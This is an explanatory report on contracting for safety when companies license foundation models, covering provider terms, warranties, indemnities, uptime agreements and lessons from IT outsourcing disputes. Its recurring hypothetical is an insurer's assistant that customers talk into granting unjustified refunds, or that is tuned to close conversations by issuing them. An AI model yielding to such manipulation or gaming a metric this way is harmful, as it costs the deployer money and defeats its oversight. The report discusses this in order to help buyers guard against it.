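# Contracting for safety when companies buy foundation models

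## What does a company buy when it licenses a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many products, such as customer-service assistants, coding tools, and software that reads medical notes or drafts letters. Few companies can afford to train one, so most buy access to a model from the firm that trained it, called the provider. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, also runs the model, changes it and eventually retires it. The company that buys access and puts the model to use is the deployer, or buyer. The two often deal through an intermediary, such as a cloud platform, a software vendor, or an integrator that assembles systems for clients.

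Unlike a company that licenses a word processor, a company that licenses a foundation model almost never gets a copy. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer gets "permission to use the Services". The model itself consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training, which stay on servers that the provider or a cloud platform runs. The customer's software sends text (a prompt) over a network and gets text back (an output). Under Anthropic's terms, the customer owns the outputs but may not duplicate the service, reverse engineer it or use it to train a competing model.

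Some providers do publish their weights. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, does so for its Qwen models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run one. A company that does this has its own copy, which changes only when the company changes it, and no outside firm stores its prompts or can switch the model off. The company also has to supply the hardware, filters and engineers, and it usually has no supplier to complain to when something goes wrong. Buyers can also rent access to models with published weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells hosted access to Qwen on its Bedrock platform, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, and customers there are renting a service rather than holding a copy.

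### Three supply routes

Companies get hosted models directly from the provider, through a cloud platform, or inside another vendor's software. The first two routes are common among large companies. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* and found that 78% had OpenAI models in production, directly or through a cloud platform.

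On the direct route, the buyer signs up with the provider and sends prompts to the provider's servers. The buyer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and decides which tools the model can use. A tool is any outside function the model may call, such as a database search or a payment. The provider keeps the weights and runs its own safety classifiers, separate programs that screen what goes in and out and can block requests the buyer would allow. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the classifiers on several current Claude models can decline a request, in which case the buyer receives a normal response with a refusal marker in it. Both sides may hold logs. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires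 it.

Writing the system prompt also doesn't give a buyer complete control over what the model does. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's rule for a buyer whose system prompt covers only customer service for one software product. Claude can typically still help a user with a general coding question, because it acts broadly unless told not to. A buyer that wants a narrower assistant has to state the limits in the system prompt.

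When a company buys a foundation model through a cloud provider, either the cloud provider or the model's developer may run it. On Bedrock, AWS runs the models itself, in accounts that the model providers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The buyer can add filters with AWS's Guardrails product and must turn on application logging itself. But AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the model on its own infrastructure and AWS handles sign-in and billing. AWS's standard compliance certifications don't cover this version, and AWS leaves due diligence to the customer. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has two hosting options for Claude. Under both, Anthropic operates the service and Azure sends the bill, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft describes Anthropic as the "data processor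 and SLA provider".

Licensing a model also doesn't settle who reads the prompts, and the answer has changed within a year. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers of that model had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' retention and human review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the data itself for up to 30 days, its own staff may review it, and nothing goes to Anthropic. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing. More than one company's filters can also apply. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes Google's own classifier, which screens images sent to Claude for child sexual abuse material, from the filters that ship with Anthropic's models.

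On the third route, the buyer may not think of itself as buying a model, because it is buying a product, such as a document-management system, that has a model built in. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026), for example, makes the models Hyland supplies through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and, where applicable, the model maker's terms. Hyland's customers therefore take on conditions from firms they never negotiated with. The vendor normally picks the model, writes the system prompt and connects the tools, and the customer sees only the settings the vendor exposes.

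| Who controls | Direct from the provider | Through a cloud platform | Inside a vendor's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider or platform, depending on who runs the model | Provider or platform; the vendor picks the model |
| Filters | Provider, plus any the buyer adds | Provider, platform and buyer, each with its own | Provider, platform and vendor |
| System prompt | Buyer | Buyer | Vendor, sometimes with room for the buyer's additions |
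| Tools | Buyer | Buyer | Vendor |
| User data | Buyer collects it; provider processes it | Buyer collects it; the firm running the model processes it | Buyer and vendor hold it; the firm running the model processes it |
| Logs | Provider's abuse logs; buyer's own | Platform's or provider's abuse logs; buyer's own, if it turns them on | Vendor's logs, and the abuse logs behind them |

### A hypothetical insurer and its contracts

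A hypothetical insurer pays 2 million dollars a year, through a cloud platform, for a model that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds up to a fixed limit without an employee's approval. The insurer wrote the system prompt and connected the model to its payment system, but it owns neither the model nor the servers.

If the insurer uses Claude on Bedrock, it has two contracts. AWS supplies the platform under its own customer agreement. According to AWS's list of third-party models, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms by using the model. If the insurer switched to Qwen, AWS would become the seller, and Alibaba would appear only as the developer named in the licence. The model provider's usage rules also apply to customers who use the model through a cloud platform, and AWS tells its public-sector customers to confirm that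 the provider permits their use before they spend engineering effort on it.

Each of these contracts has several parts. An order form, where there is one, sets price, volume and duration. The main terms cover ownership, payment, liability and how to end the deal. A usage policy lists what the customer may not do. There are also service-specific terms, a data processing addendum (the part on personal data) and sometimes a service-level agreement. OpenAI's *Business Terms* combines the service terms, usage policies and order form into a single "Agreement", and other providers do much the same.

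A buyer who reads only the main terms can miss others that override them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, take precedence wherever they conflict with the main terms. Anthropic may also update its commercial terms by posting a new version, which takes effect 30 days later, while any other amendment needs both parties' signatures. A buyer that wants a promise the provider cannot change alone therefore needs it in a signed document.

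A buyer's engineers rely on many statements in the technical documentation, but Anthropic's terms do not list the developer documentation among the documents that make up the agreement. They list the usage policy, the regions policy, the service-specific terms, the data addendum and the pricing page. An insurer that wanted to sue over a sentence on a developer page would first have to argue that the sentence was a promise.

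How much of this a buyer can change depends largely on its size. Two lawyers at Goodwin, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describe off-the-shelf agreements for small users, enterprise versions for larger ones, and negotiated deals for "just the largest customers". Paying more typically buys additional contractual protection. Buyers also ask vendors to sign AI addenda, contract attachments that may cover bias, human oversight, log-keeping or notice of safety problems.

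### Warranties, indemnities, caps and credits

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is or will be true, and if the promise is broken, the other party has a legal claim. Anthropic, for example, warrants that it has the authority to enter into the contract, but not that outputs are accurate.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified kinds of claims, usually claims by third parties. Anthropic promises to defend a paying customer, and to pay the judgment, if someone sues because Claude's output infringed their intellectual property. That indemnity could apply if a publisher sued the insurer because the model had copied the publisher's text into a reply, but it would not apply if a policyholder sued because the model had wrongly told her that her roof was covered.

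A liability cap is the most that one party can be made to pay the other under the contract. Anthropic's terms set it at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. The insurer's cap would be at most about 2 million dollars. Three months into the contract, with even spending, it would be about 500,000 dollars. The cap does not apply to Anthropic's indemnity for intellectual property claims.

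A service-level agreement, or SLA, sets measured targets for a service and the consequences of missing them, usually a service credit, which is a discount on later bills. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) sets a target of 99.9% monthly uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of complete outage in a 30-day month. The credit is 10% of the month's charges if uptime falls below 99.9%, 25% below 99% and 100% below 95%. If the insurer's model went down for eleven hours in one month, uptime would be about 98.5%. If all the insurer's spending counted as Bedrock charges in one region, its monthly bill would be roughly 167,000 dollars and the 25% credit about 42,000. The insurer would have to claim the credit, with request logs to prove the outage, and would have no other remedy unless its agreement with AWS provided otherwise.

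### Model names

A buyer also needs to know which model it is paying for, which depends on the model name in its software. A pinned version is a name meant to keep referring to one fixed model. An alias is a general name that the provider may point to a newer model. In Anthropic's older naming scheme, "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is a pinned version that includes its release date, and "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated release of that model. Anthropic said in *The next generation of Claude Models* that it typically moved aliases within a week of a new release, and recommended pinned versions for products in live use.

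A model's name does not reliably show whether it is pinned, however. Anthropic has left dates out of its model names since the 4.6 generation, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is pinned. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls the belief that such names are aliases a common misconception. It also explains that the weights behind a name stay fixed, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can change, which occasionally shifts the model's observable behaviour slightly. The insurer could pin its model, test it thoroughly, and still find some months later that customers were getting refusals they had not got before. Each name also has its own retirement schedule.

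### Safety properties

A safety property is a harm-related statement about what the model will or will not do under stated conditions. One for the insurer might read: "The model will not issue a refund to a customer who has no valid claim, even if the customer tries to talk it into one." The insurer can enforce its refund limit without a promise like this, because it controls the payment tool and can program it to reject any larger amount. It needs the promise to guard against many small, unjustified refunds, because whether customers can talk the model into those depends on the model.

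The uptime commitment in the Bedrock agreement does not measure safety. AWS counts a request as an error only if it returns a 500 code, the standard signal that a server has failed. A request that produces a fraudulent refund therefore counts as successful, and so does one where a classifier refuses to answer a policyholder, if the refusal comes back as a normal response.

Accuracy overlaps with safety without matching it. A wrong answer about office hours is inaccurate and harms nobody much. A correct explanation of which claims the insurer pays without an inspection is accurate, and useful mainly to people planning fraud. Data protection concerns who stores personal information, for how long and for what purpose. Anthropic's promise not to train on customers' content belongs there, and Anthropic could keep it perfectly while the model misled every customer it dealt with. (A model that read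 one policyholder's file out to another would breach data protection and safety together.)

Providers publish accounts of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, states the company's intentions and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Without stated conditions and a threshold for failure, a buyer could not easily show that the provider had fallen short of those intentions.

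A buyer that wants a safety property from a contract has three tasks. It must specify the property in terms that can be applied by an outsider, such as the single arbitrator who decides disputes under Anthropic's standard terms. It must check whether the model has the property, before launch and throughout its use. And it must enforce the promise by obtaining a worthwhile remedy when the model falls short. The insurer can keep a record of every conversation and refund, but it cannot see the weights or recent changes to the provider's classifiers. If its contract doesn't mention unjustified refunds, even a complete record of them may get it nothing from the provider.

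## What do standard contracts promise about a model's behaviour?

Anthropic's standard terms contain no promise about how Claude behaves. Anthropic supplies its services and their outputs "as is" and "as available", and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. It also disclaims the warranties that the law would otherwise imply in a sale, such as fitness for a particular purpose. The same disclaimers cover the developer documentation, because Anthropic defines its services to include it.

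The customer must judge whether an output suits its use and whether a person should review it first. It must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them. An insurer that installed an assistant to answer policyholders' questions about their cover would have to tell them to check the assistant's answers.

One clause that comes closer to a promise requires each party to comply with the laws that apply to it, which for Anthropic means the laws on providing the service. If a statute required providers to test their models for some hazard and Anthropic skipped the test, a customer could argue that Anthropic had broken the contract as well as the law. The customer would still have to show a loss, and the cap of 12 months' fees would apply.

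Google and Microsoft also concentrate their promises on intellectual property and data. The two Goodwin lawyers who wrote for IAPP about two years after ChatGPT's launch found that both companies, like OpenAI, offered paying customers an indemnity against intellectual property claims. The indemnity could depend on the customer following product instructions exactly. For its paid Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft also promised that customers' prompts and outputs would not be made available to other customers or OpenAI, or used to improve the models. The lawyers noted that vendors often gave no warranty of accuracy.

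### OpenAI's documentation warranty

In its Services Agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warrants that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation". The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. The copy that OpenAI offers US government buyers, which the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026, keeps the warranty word for word, so the current public version very probably does too.

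The value of this warranty depends on what counts as documentation. OpenAI defines it as "the documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". This definition is circular and includes no list or web address, although OpenAI defines its policies by a closed list and its security measures by a link. Developer pages surely qualify, so the customer has a claim if one of them describes a setting that makes the model answer in a fixed format and the setting does not work.

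Two other kinds of document matter more for safety. A system card is the report a provider publishes with a new model on how it tested the model and what risks it found. A behaviour specification describes how a model should behave, as Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec do. Both kinds are public and document the model in the ordinary sense of the word. A buyer could also argue that OpenAI knows how to write a closed definition and chose not to write one here.

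OpenAI could argue that the contractual "Documentation" does not include system cards or the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, identify its developer site as the documentation that API customers must follow. The Services Agreement also refers customers to the Documentation for their usage limits, the sort of detail that belongs in a technical manual. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, the company's index of legal documents, lists neither system cards nor the Model Spec, but this is weak evidence because the index also omits the developer documentation.

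On the wording alone, the buyer probably has the better argument that a system card is documentation. It would be harder for the buyer to show that the service failed to conform to it. A system card mostly reports how often the model misbehaved on certain tests, and a model that later approves bad refunds for the insurer has not contradicted that report. A specification mostly sets out aims, which a model can miss without making the document false. The buyer would have a stronger claim based on statements about the safeguards OpenAI runs. If a system card described a classifier that screens every request for some kind of content, and OpenAI had switched it off, the service would no longer match the card.

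The disclaimer that follows the warranty narrows it further. OpenAI supplies the services "as is" subject to the warranty. A separate sentence, without that qualification, declines to guarantee that the services will meet the customer's expectations or that "Customer Content", which includes outputs, will be accurate. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) shows the same wording still in force in July. An arbitrator might read the two sentences together, or might let the second defeat any claim about a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* more explicitly disclaims responsibility for advice, diagnosis and treatment "notwithstanding any warranties" in the main agreement.

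OpenAI also writes the pages it has promised to match, and the agreement does not specify which version applies. A buyer with enough leverage can address both problems in the order form, which overrides the rest of OpenAI's agreement. One sentence there could name the model's system card, by date, as documentation. Some buyers' AI addenda already require the vendor to provide a model card, which is similar to a system card but usually shorter. A document that OpenAI "provides to Customer" fits the agreement's definition of documentation better than one the buyer found on a website.

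### What the customer promises in return

The customer makes more promises than it receives. Both providers' terms require it to follow the usage policy and ensure that its users do too. OpenAI also requires API customers to use the service in line with its documentation, and its warranty covers only use that complies with the agreement. A customer that departs from the documentation may therefore lose the warranty that the service will work as documented.

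OpenAI's customers may not bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations". They also have a financial reason to keep its filters on. OpenAI indemnifies API customers against claims that an output infringes intellectual property, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. The word "relevant" may limit the exclusion, but OpenAI does not have to show that the unused feature would have prevented the infringement.

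The indemnities that customers give in return cover more than intellectual property claims. Anthropic's customers must cover third-party claims about their inputs and about uses that break its rules. OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to Customer Content and to any application they build on the API. The Customer Content clause applied to inputs in OpenAI's earlier business terms, and the May 2025 agreement extended it to outputs. If an insurer's assistant wrongly told a policyholder that her roof was covered and she sued OpenAI, the insurer would have to defend OpenAI and pay whatever OpenAI owed her, including legal fees.

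That payment is uncapped because both providers exempt indemnities from the cap. If the insurer sued OpenAI over the same answer, it could recover at most a year's fees, about 2 million dollars, unless it could prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

| Term | Anthropic's current Commercial Terms | OpenAI's Services Agreement, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | None ("as is") | Conforms in all material respects with the documentation |
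| Who judges outputs | Customer | Customer |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims, with conditions on safety features |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about inputs and about uses that break the rules | Claims about inputs, outputs, the customer's applications and uses that break the agreement |
| Cap on other claims | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

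The allocation of responsibility is even clearer for agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Customers who use OpenAI's own agent features are responsible for the actions the agents take, the content they share and the transactions they make. These customers must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences.

### What uptime agreements cover

Neither Anthropic's standard terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement sets an uptime target, and Anthropic expressly declines to promise uninterrupted service. Buyers get a target from a separate agreement, such as the one AWS publishes for Bedrock, which sets a 99.9% uptime target and a scale of credits for missing it.

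If the insurer's assistant sends 100,000 requests in a month, AWS could fail about 100 of them under a 99.9% uptime commitment without owing a credit. Harmful answers would not count towards the 100, because AWS counts only server failures.

An uptime target may give the operator a slight incentive to skip safety screening. When a safety classifier crashes, the operator can return an error, which counts against uptime, or let requests through unscreened, which does not. A standard uptime agreement gives the operator no reason to prefer the error, so a buyer that cares about screening would want the contract to specify which happens.

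Standard contracts promise even less about trial versions. OpenAI warns that its beta services may be less reliable than its finished ones, reserves the right to change them without notice, and accepts no liability for them.

### Surveys of AI vendor contracts

These terms are not unusually harsh, and on some points the largest providers offer more than most AI vendors do. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (March 2025) gives figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts for fairness, comparing AI vendors' contracts with software subscriptions generally. Among the AI vendors, 17% warranted that their product would match its documentation, as OpenAI does, against 42% in the wider software market. A third offered an intellectual property indemnity, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. The AI vendors were also slightly more likely to cap their own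 liability (88% against 81%) and slightly less likely to cap the customer's (38% against 44%).

Sneider (2026), in *AI Vendor Contract Negotiation*, repeats the 88% figure as the share of AI vendors that cap liability at a single month's fees, which is almost certainly wrong. The matching figure for ordinary software is 81%, yet most software subscriptions cap liability at 12 months' fees, according to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet)*. The two percentages make sense together only if they count contracts with a cap of any size.

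Disclaimers are common outside AI too. ConductAtlas found clauses like OpenAI's on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or 83%. The category is loose, since it includes a Netflix clause that doesn't guarantee picture quality on a customer's screen. Still, a software buyer twenty years ago would have recognised most of Anthropic's warranty section.

Published terms are also only a starting point for negotiation. An analysis on the site Legal Evolution drew on 880 vendors' forms, 117 customers' forms and 289 negotiated technology agreements, and treated the negotiated agreements as the real measure of market terms. Market terms for AI have not settled, and TermScout declines to score AI clauses as favourable or unfavourable because it has no stable benchmark. Thoughtriver's guide *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (July 2026) lists limits on training data and notice of incidents among the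 clauses becoming standard, but accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as still contested.

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines the terms of AI coding tools. Two researchers separately read 14 documents from nine providers, as they stood on 12 February 2026, and coded the clauses for ownership, responsibility, data use, and whether the wording anticipated automated use. The providers consistently gave users rights in the output and left them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. They differed over indemnities. Replit makes users cover any loss that their use causes Replit, and JetBrains makes them cover claims about both inputs and outputs.

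Treude argues that providers treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however much of the work the agent did on its own. OpenAI's clause on agents shows that this holds for business terms too. But Treude's sample makes the terms look worse than they would be for a large company. For Anthropic, it uses the consumer terms, which cap liability at the greater of 100 dollars and the amount paid.

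### The case for disclaiming warranties

Providers have a serious argument for these terms. The same model is used in products that draft birthday messages, summarise contracts and answer patients' questions. The provider doesn't design these products or see most of them. The deployer writes the system prompt, picks the tools and decides whether a person checks the output.

Suppose a provider has 100 customers, each paying $100,000 a year. Ninety-five use the model for internal drafting, where bad outputs cost each of them about $1,000 a year. Five use it to advise patients, where the expected loss is $500,000 each. A warranty covering all these losses would cost the provider about $2.6 million a year. If the provider spread that cost evenly, each customer would pay almost $26,000 more, which is about 26 times what a drafting customer expects to lose. The drafting customers would leave for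 a competitor that offered no warranty, and the remaining five would have to bear the full cost of their own losses.

Charging each customer for its own risk would solve this, but the provider would have to know what each customer does, and many buyers insist that it should not. The Goodwin lawyers describe "zero data retention" options, under which the provider keeps no copy of requests or responses. Banks and hospitals value these options.

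Two further problems make a warranty expensive. A buyer with full cover has less reason to test its product or pay for human review, although it is often best placed to catch mistakes. One defect in a model can also reach every customer at once, whereas a home insurer can rely on most houses not burning down in the same week. No one yet knows how to guarantee what a large model will do with every possible input, so a broad warranty would amount to insurance against events the provider cannot reliably prevent.

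This argument works well against a mandatory warranty covering every use, but less well against an optional one. The Goodwin lawyers report that more expensive enterprise plans can already come with higher liability caps. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable requests for information about how they use the service, so a provider that needed this information to price a warranty could ask for it. OpenAI already sorts uses by risk, since it declares its services unsuitable for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

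Anthropic and OpenAI also cover the risk that an output infringes copyright, without a cap, even though that risk depends partly on what the customer asked for and what it did with the answer, and the provider sees little of either. They exclude the parts the customer controls, such as its own inputs and its changes to the output. A provider could write a safety promise the same way. In an addendum for US government customers, OpenAI already requires chat applications to keep to set topics or base their answers on trusted documents. A provider could test a model under conditions like those and warrant the result for customers who kept to them. However, much of the copyright risk comes from training data the provider chose, whereas a bad refund may be caused as much by the insurer's system prompt as by the model.

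The argument about unseen uses does not apply to facts about the provider's own conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI know which weights they are serving, which classifiers are running, what their tests found and whether they have changed anything since. A promise about those facts puts the same burden on the provider whether the customer is drafting birthday messages or advising patients.

OpenAI already makes similar promises about security. It commits to a published set of security measures and gives customers an independent audit report once a year on request. If it breaks the commitment, its exclusion of indirect losses no longer applies, though the overall liability cap does. Its standard agreement has no equivalent promise about safety testing or filters. With one, if the insurer's assistant began approving bad refunds in the week that OpenAI removed a classifier it had promised to keep running,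 the insurer could argue that OpenAI had broken the agreement. The promise would not cover every bad refund.

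## What does IT outsourcing show about buying quality by contract?

Companies outsourced IT long before foundation models existed. In these deals, a supplier takes over some or all of a client's data centres, software or support desks, usually for several years. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani's *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement* cites a forecast of $224 billion for the American industry in 2007. Clients often wanted better service as well as lower costs, and the results were mixed.

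### What the buyer cannot see

Economists trace much of the difficulty to what the buyer cannot see. Before signing, the supplier has hidden information about its service. For example, an AI provider may know from its own tests that its model is easy to manipulate. After signing, the supplier can take hidden actions, such as moving its best engineers to another client or loosening a safety classifier to save money.

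Neither problem matters much if the buyer can judge the result. A company whose payroll supplier pays people the wrong amount will hear about it within days. But buyers cannot judge the quality of some goods, called credence goods, even after using them. Car repairs are a standard example, because the driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part.

Much of a model's safety is a credence good. The insurer in the earlier examples has a record of every refund its assistant grants, but a false claim about a burst pipe can look just like a true one. If the insurer finds few bad refunds, the model may be resisting fraud well, or the fraud may be going undetected.

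The insurer cannot solve this by writing everything into the contract, because the parties cannot foresee every situation, and describing the ones they can takes time and legal fees. Economists call the resulting contracts incomplete. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, the decision usually falls to whoever controls the thing in question, and the provider controls a hosted model. If the contract doesn't mention new filters, the provider can add one. A buyer that has built its systems around the model may have to accept the change, a problem economists call hold-up.

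### Paying for what is easy to measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when a buyer can measure only some of a supplier's tasks. If more effort on one task means less on the others, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani apply this model to outsourcing, treating cost cutting as easy to measure and quality improvement as hard to measure.

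In this version the client's benefit is e₁ + γe₂. Here e₁ and e₂ are the supplier's efforts on cost and quality, and γ is the importance of quality relative to cost. The client cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed fee plus a share, α, of a noisy measure of cost savings. If it cannot measure quality at all, its best choice of α is:

α = (1 − γC₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

In this formula, r is the supplier's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the cost measure. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly the cost of each kind of effort rises as the supplier does more of it. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other.

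Suppose C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, C₁₂ is 0.5 and rσ² is 1. A client that cares only about cost should set α at about 0.57, so that the supplier keeps 57 cents of each dollar of measured savings. If quality matters as much as cost, α falls to about 0.29. If quality matters twice as much, α is zero, and the client should pay a flat fee even though it has a usable measure of cost. (This makes sense only if the supplier will do a reasonable job on both tasks without a bonus.)

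The insurer would have the same problem if it paid a vendor for each conversation its assistant closed without human help. The vendor would adjust the assistant to close more conversations, and the assistant can close one quickly by granting a refund.

Clients often respond by adding metrics, each of which can be gamed in a different way. For instance, a supplier can meet a response-time target by taking shortcuts, but a satisfaction survey makes that less attractive. In the model, extra metrics help the client control the supplier's wasteful behaviour even when none of them measures quality more precisely.

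### What surveys of outsourcing clients found

Fitoussi and Gurbaxani tested these predictions on 55 outsourcing contracts. They approached 291 firms in 2005 and surveyed senior IT executives at the 42 that agreed, most of them very large companies. About 65% of the contracts included a metric for reductions in IT costs, and 47% included one for the quality of IT services. The more a client cared about quality relative to cost, the less likely its contract was to include the cost metric, as the theory predicts. Contracts that put unusual weight on quality also had almost two more metrics than other contracts.

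But clients with more metrics were less satisfied with the quality they got. Each additional metric went with a drop of about 0.09 points on a five-point scale. This is only a correlation from a small sample. Clients with the hardest projects may write the most metrics and also end up the most disappointed.

The two authors also describe the photocopier company Xerox's contract with EDS, a large outsourcing firm. Xerox set detailed metrics for many objectives but not for some less tangible ones that mattered to it, and some years later it concluded that EDS had invested too little in those. Suppliers' executives similarly describe exceeding the targets in many service-level agreements while the client is still unhappy.

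Clients can also manage a supplier through trust, shared information and joint problem-solving, which is called relational governance. *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) reports, from survey data on information services, that managers with more customised contracts also tended to have closer relationships with suppliers, and that the combination was associated with better performance. These findings contradict some theorists' view that relational governance is a substitute for a detailed contract, or that a detailed contract would undermine it.

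Researchers who surveyed IT executives in South Korea reached a similar conclusion about service-level agreements. They sorted eleven parts of an agreement into three groups, covering its foundations, how the parties handle change, and governance. Well-structured agreements were associated with better relationships overall, but the provisions on change appeared to reduce trust and commitment. This is awkward for AI buyers, who need provisions on change more than most buyers do. Neither survey shows that a better contract causes a better relationship, because clients and suppliers who already work well together may find it easier to agree on a good contract.

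### Indiana v. IBM

Indiana's contract with IBM to modernise the state's welfare system had nearly everything a careful buyer would ask for. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) describes a ten-year, $1.3 billion agreement, signed in December 2006, under which people would apply for benefits online or by phone instead of meeting a caseworker. The agreement ran to more than 160 pages, plus 44 exhibits, schedules and appendices. It listed policy objectives, such as accurate and timely decisions about who qualified for benefits, and eight standards for judging IBM's performance. IBM also had to pay set amounts, called liquidated damages, when it missed certain targets.

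The new system had problems from the start, including long waits and slow decisions on applications. IBM consistently missed some of its timeliness targets and paid the liquidated damages. The accuracy targets were to apply only once the system was running statewide. It reached 59 of the 92 counties, so those targets never took effect.

In March 2009 the State sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM argued that many of them did not relate to anything the contract measured, but agreed to work on them. The State terminated the contract that October, having paid IBM more than $437 million, and each side sued the other.

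Courts rarely decide whether poor service justified ending an outsourcing contract, according to a commentary on JD Supra. In this case, the trial judge ruled that it did not, partly because IBM had paid the liquidated damages, which the judge treated as another way of performing the contract. The Court of Appeals reversed that ruling. The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court* quotes the court's chief judge as saying that "the heart of this contract" was providing services to the poor in a way that complied with federal law.

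The Indiana Supreme Court also ruled for the State, but on narrower grounds. It held that the policy objectives could not by themselves impose duties on IBM, because a clause barred them from expanding its obligations. They counted because one of the contract's performance standards was IBM's efforts to help the State achieve them. Another standard was the State's satisfaction, and IBM executives had admitted that the State had good reason to be dissatisfied. Paying liquidated damages did not excuse the failures, because the contract expressly preserved the State's right to terminate.

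A trial judge awarded Indiana $128 million in its case with IBM in 2017, according to *State of Indiana Awarded $128 Million in IBM Case* (2017), a news release from the State's lawyers, Barnes & Thornburg. The State owed IBM about $50 million for other items, so its net award was roughly $78 million before interest. In 2019, ten years after the State ended the contract, the Indiana Supreme Court upheld $125 million in direct damages (Indiana Courts, 2019).

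The ruling depended on the wording of one contract under Indiana law, but AI buyers can still learn from that wording. Anthropic's constitution for Claude resembles Indiana's policy objectives without the performance standards. To rely on it, a buyer would have to tie it to standards the provider had agreed to be judged by. A buyer that accepts service credits as its only remedy also gives up the termination argument that helped Indiana win.

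### Horizon and the supplier's records

Indiana's officials could see the queues and hear the complaints, but the UK Post Office needed evidence that its supplier held. Post Office branches have used Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu, since late 1999. Subpostmasters, who run branches for the Post Office, had to cover any cash shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office also took many of them to court over such shortfalls, although bugs in Horizon could produce them. In its *Phase 4 Written Closing Submissions* (2024) to a public inquiry into the scandal, Fujitsu accepted that information from Horizon was instrumental to a number of wrongful prosecutions.

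The best evidence about a disputed shortfall was the audit data, a complete record of what had happened at the branch, including the keys staff pressed. Fujitsu held this data and, according to Denham's *First Witness Statement*, Fujitsu staff extracted it in a secure room at the company's offices. The Post Office usually relied instead on its own management data, from a system called Credence.

The difference mattered in a case from the village of Lepton. In October 2012 a customer there paid a phone bill of £76.09. According to Credence, the subpostmaster had reversed the payment, so the Post Office billed him for it. He paid, but denied reversing it and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. In his 2019 High Court judgment, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), Mr Justice Fraser observed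 that the error would never have come to light if the subpostmaster had paid without disputing the bill. Fraser could think of no sensible reason not to consult the audit data in a dispute.

One likely reason was cost. The judge heard that Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, though the parties could not agree on the figures. Some Post Office documents suggested that the charges had discouraged staff from making requests. Fujitsu says instead that its contracts between 2002 and 2006 had no charge per request, but that the annual fee could rise if the Post Office wanted a higher limit. On either account, the Post Office had a financial reason to look at the evidence less often.

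Fujitsu has an interest in blaming its client, but it makes a strong point that the Post Office rarely asked for audit data. In eight of the inquiry's case studies, the Post Office appears to have obtained none, and some staff who worked on prosecutions did not know they could request it. Better access rights would not have been enough unless people knew about them and wanted to use them.

The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu to investigate Fujitsu's own system. When one subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, disputed her shortfalls, the Post Office promised her MP a full investigation. The judge concluded that the investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Group Litigation*). *The Post Office litigation*, a guide for IT customers by the law firm Travers Smith, advises that it is sometimes worth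 paying an independent third party to investigate.

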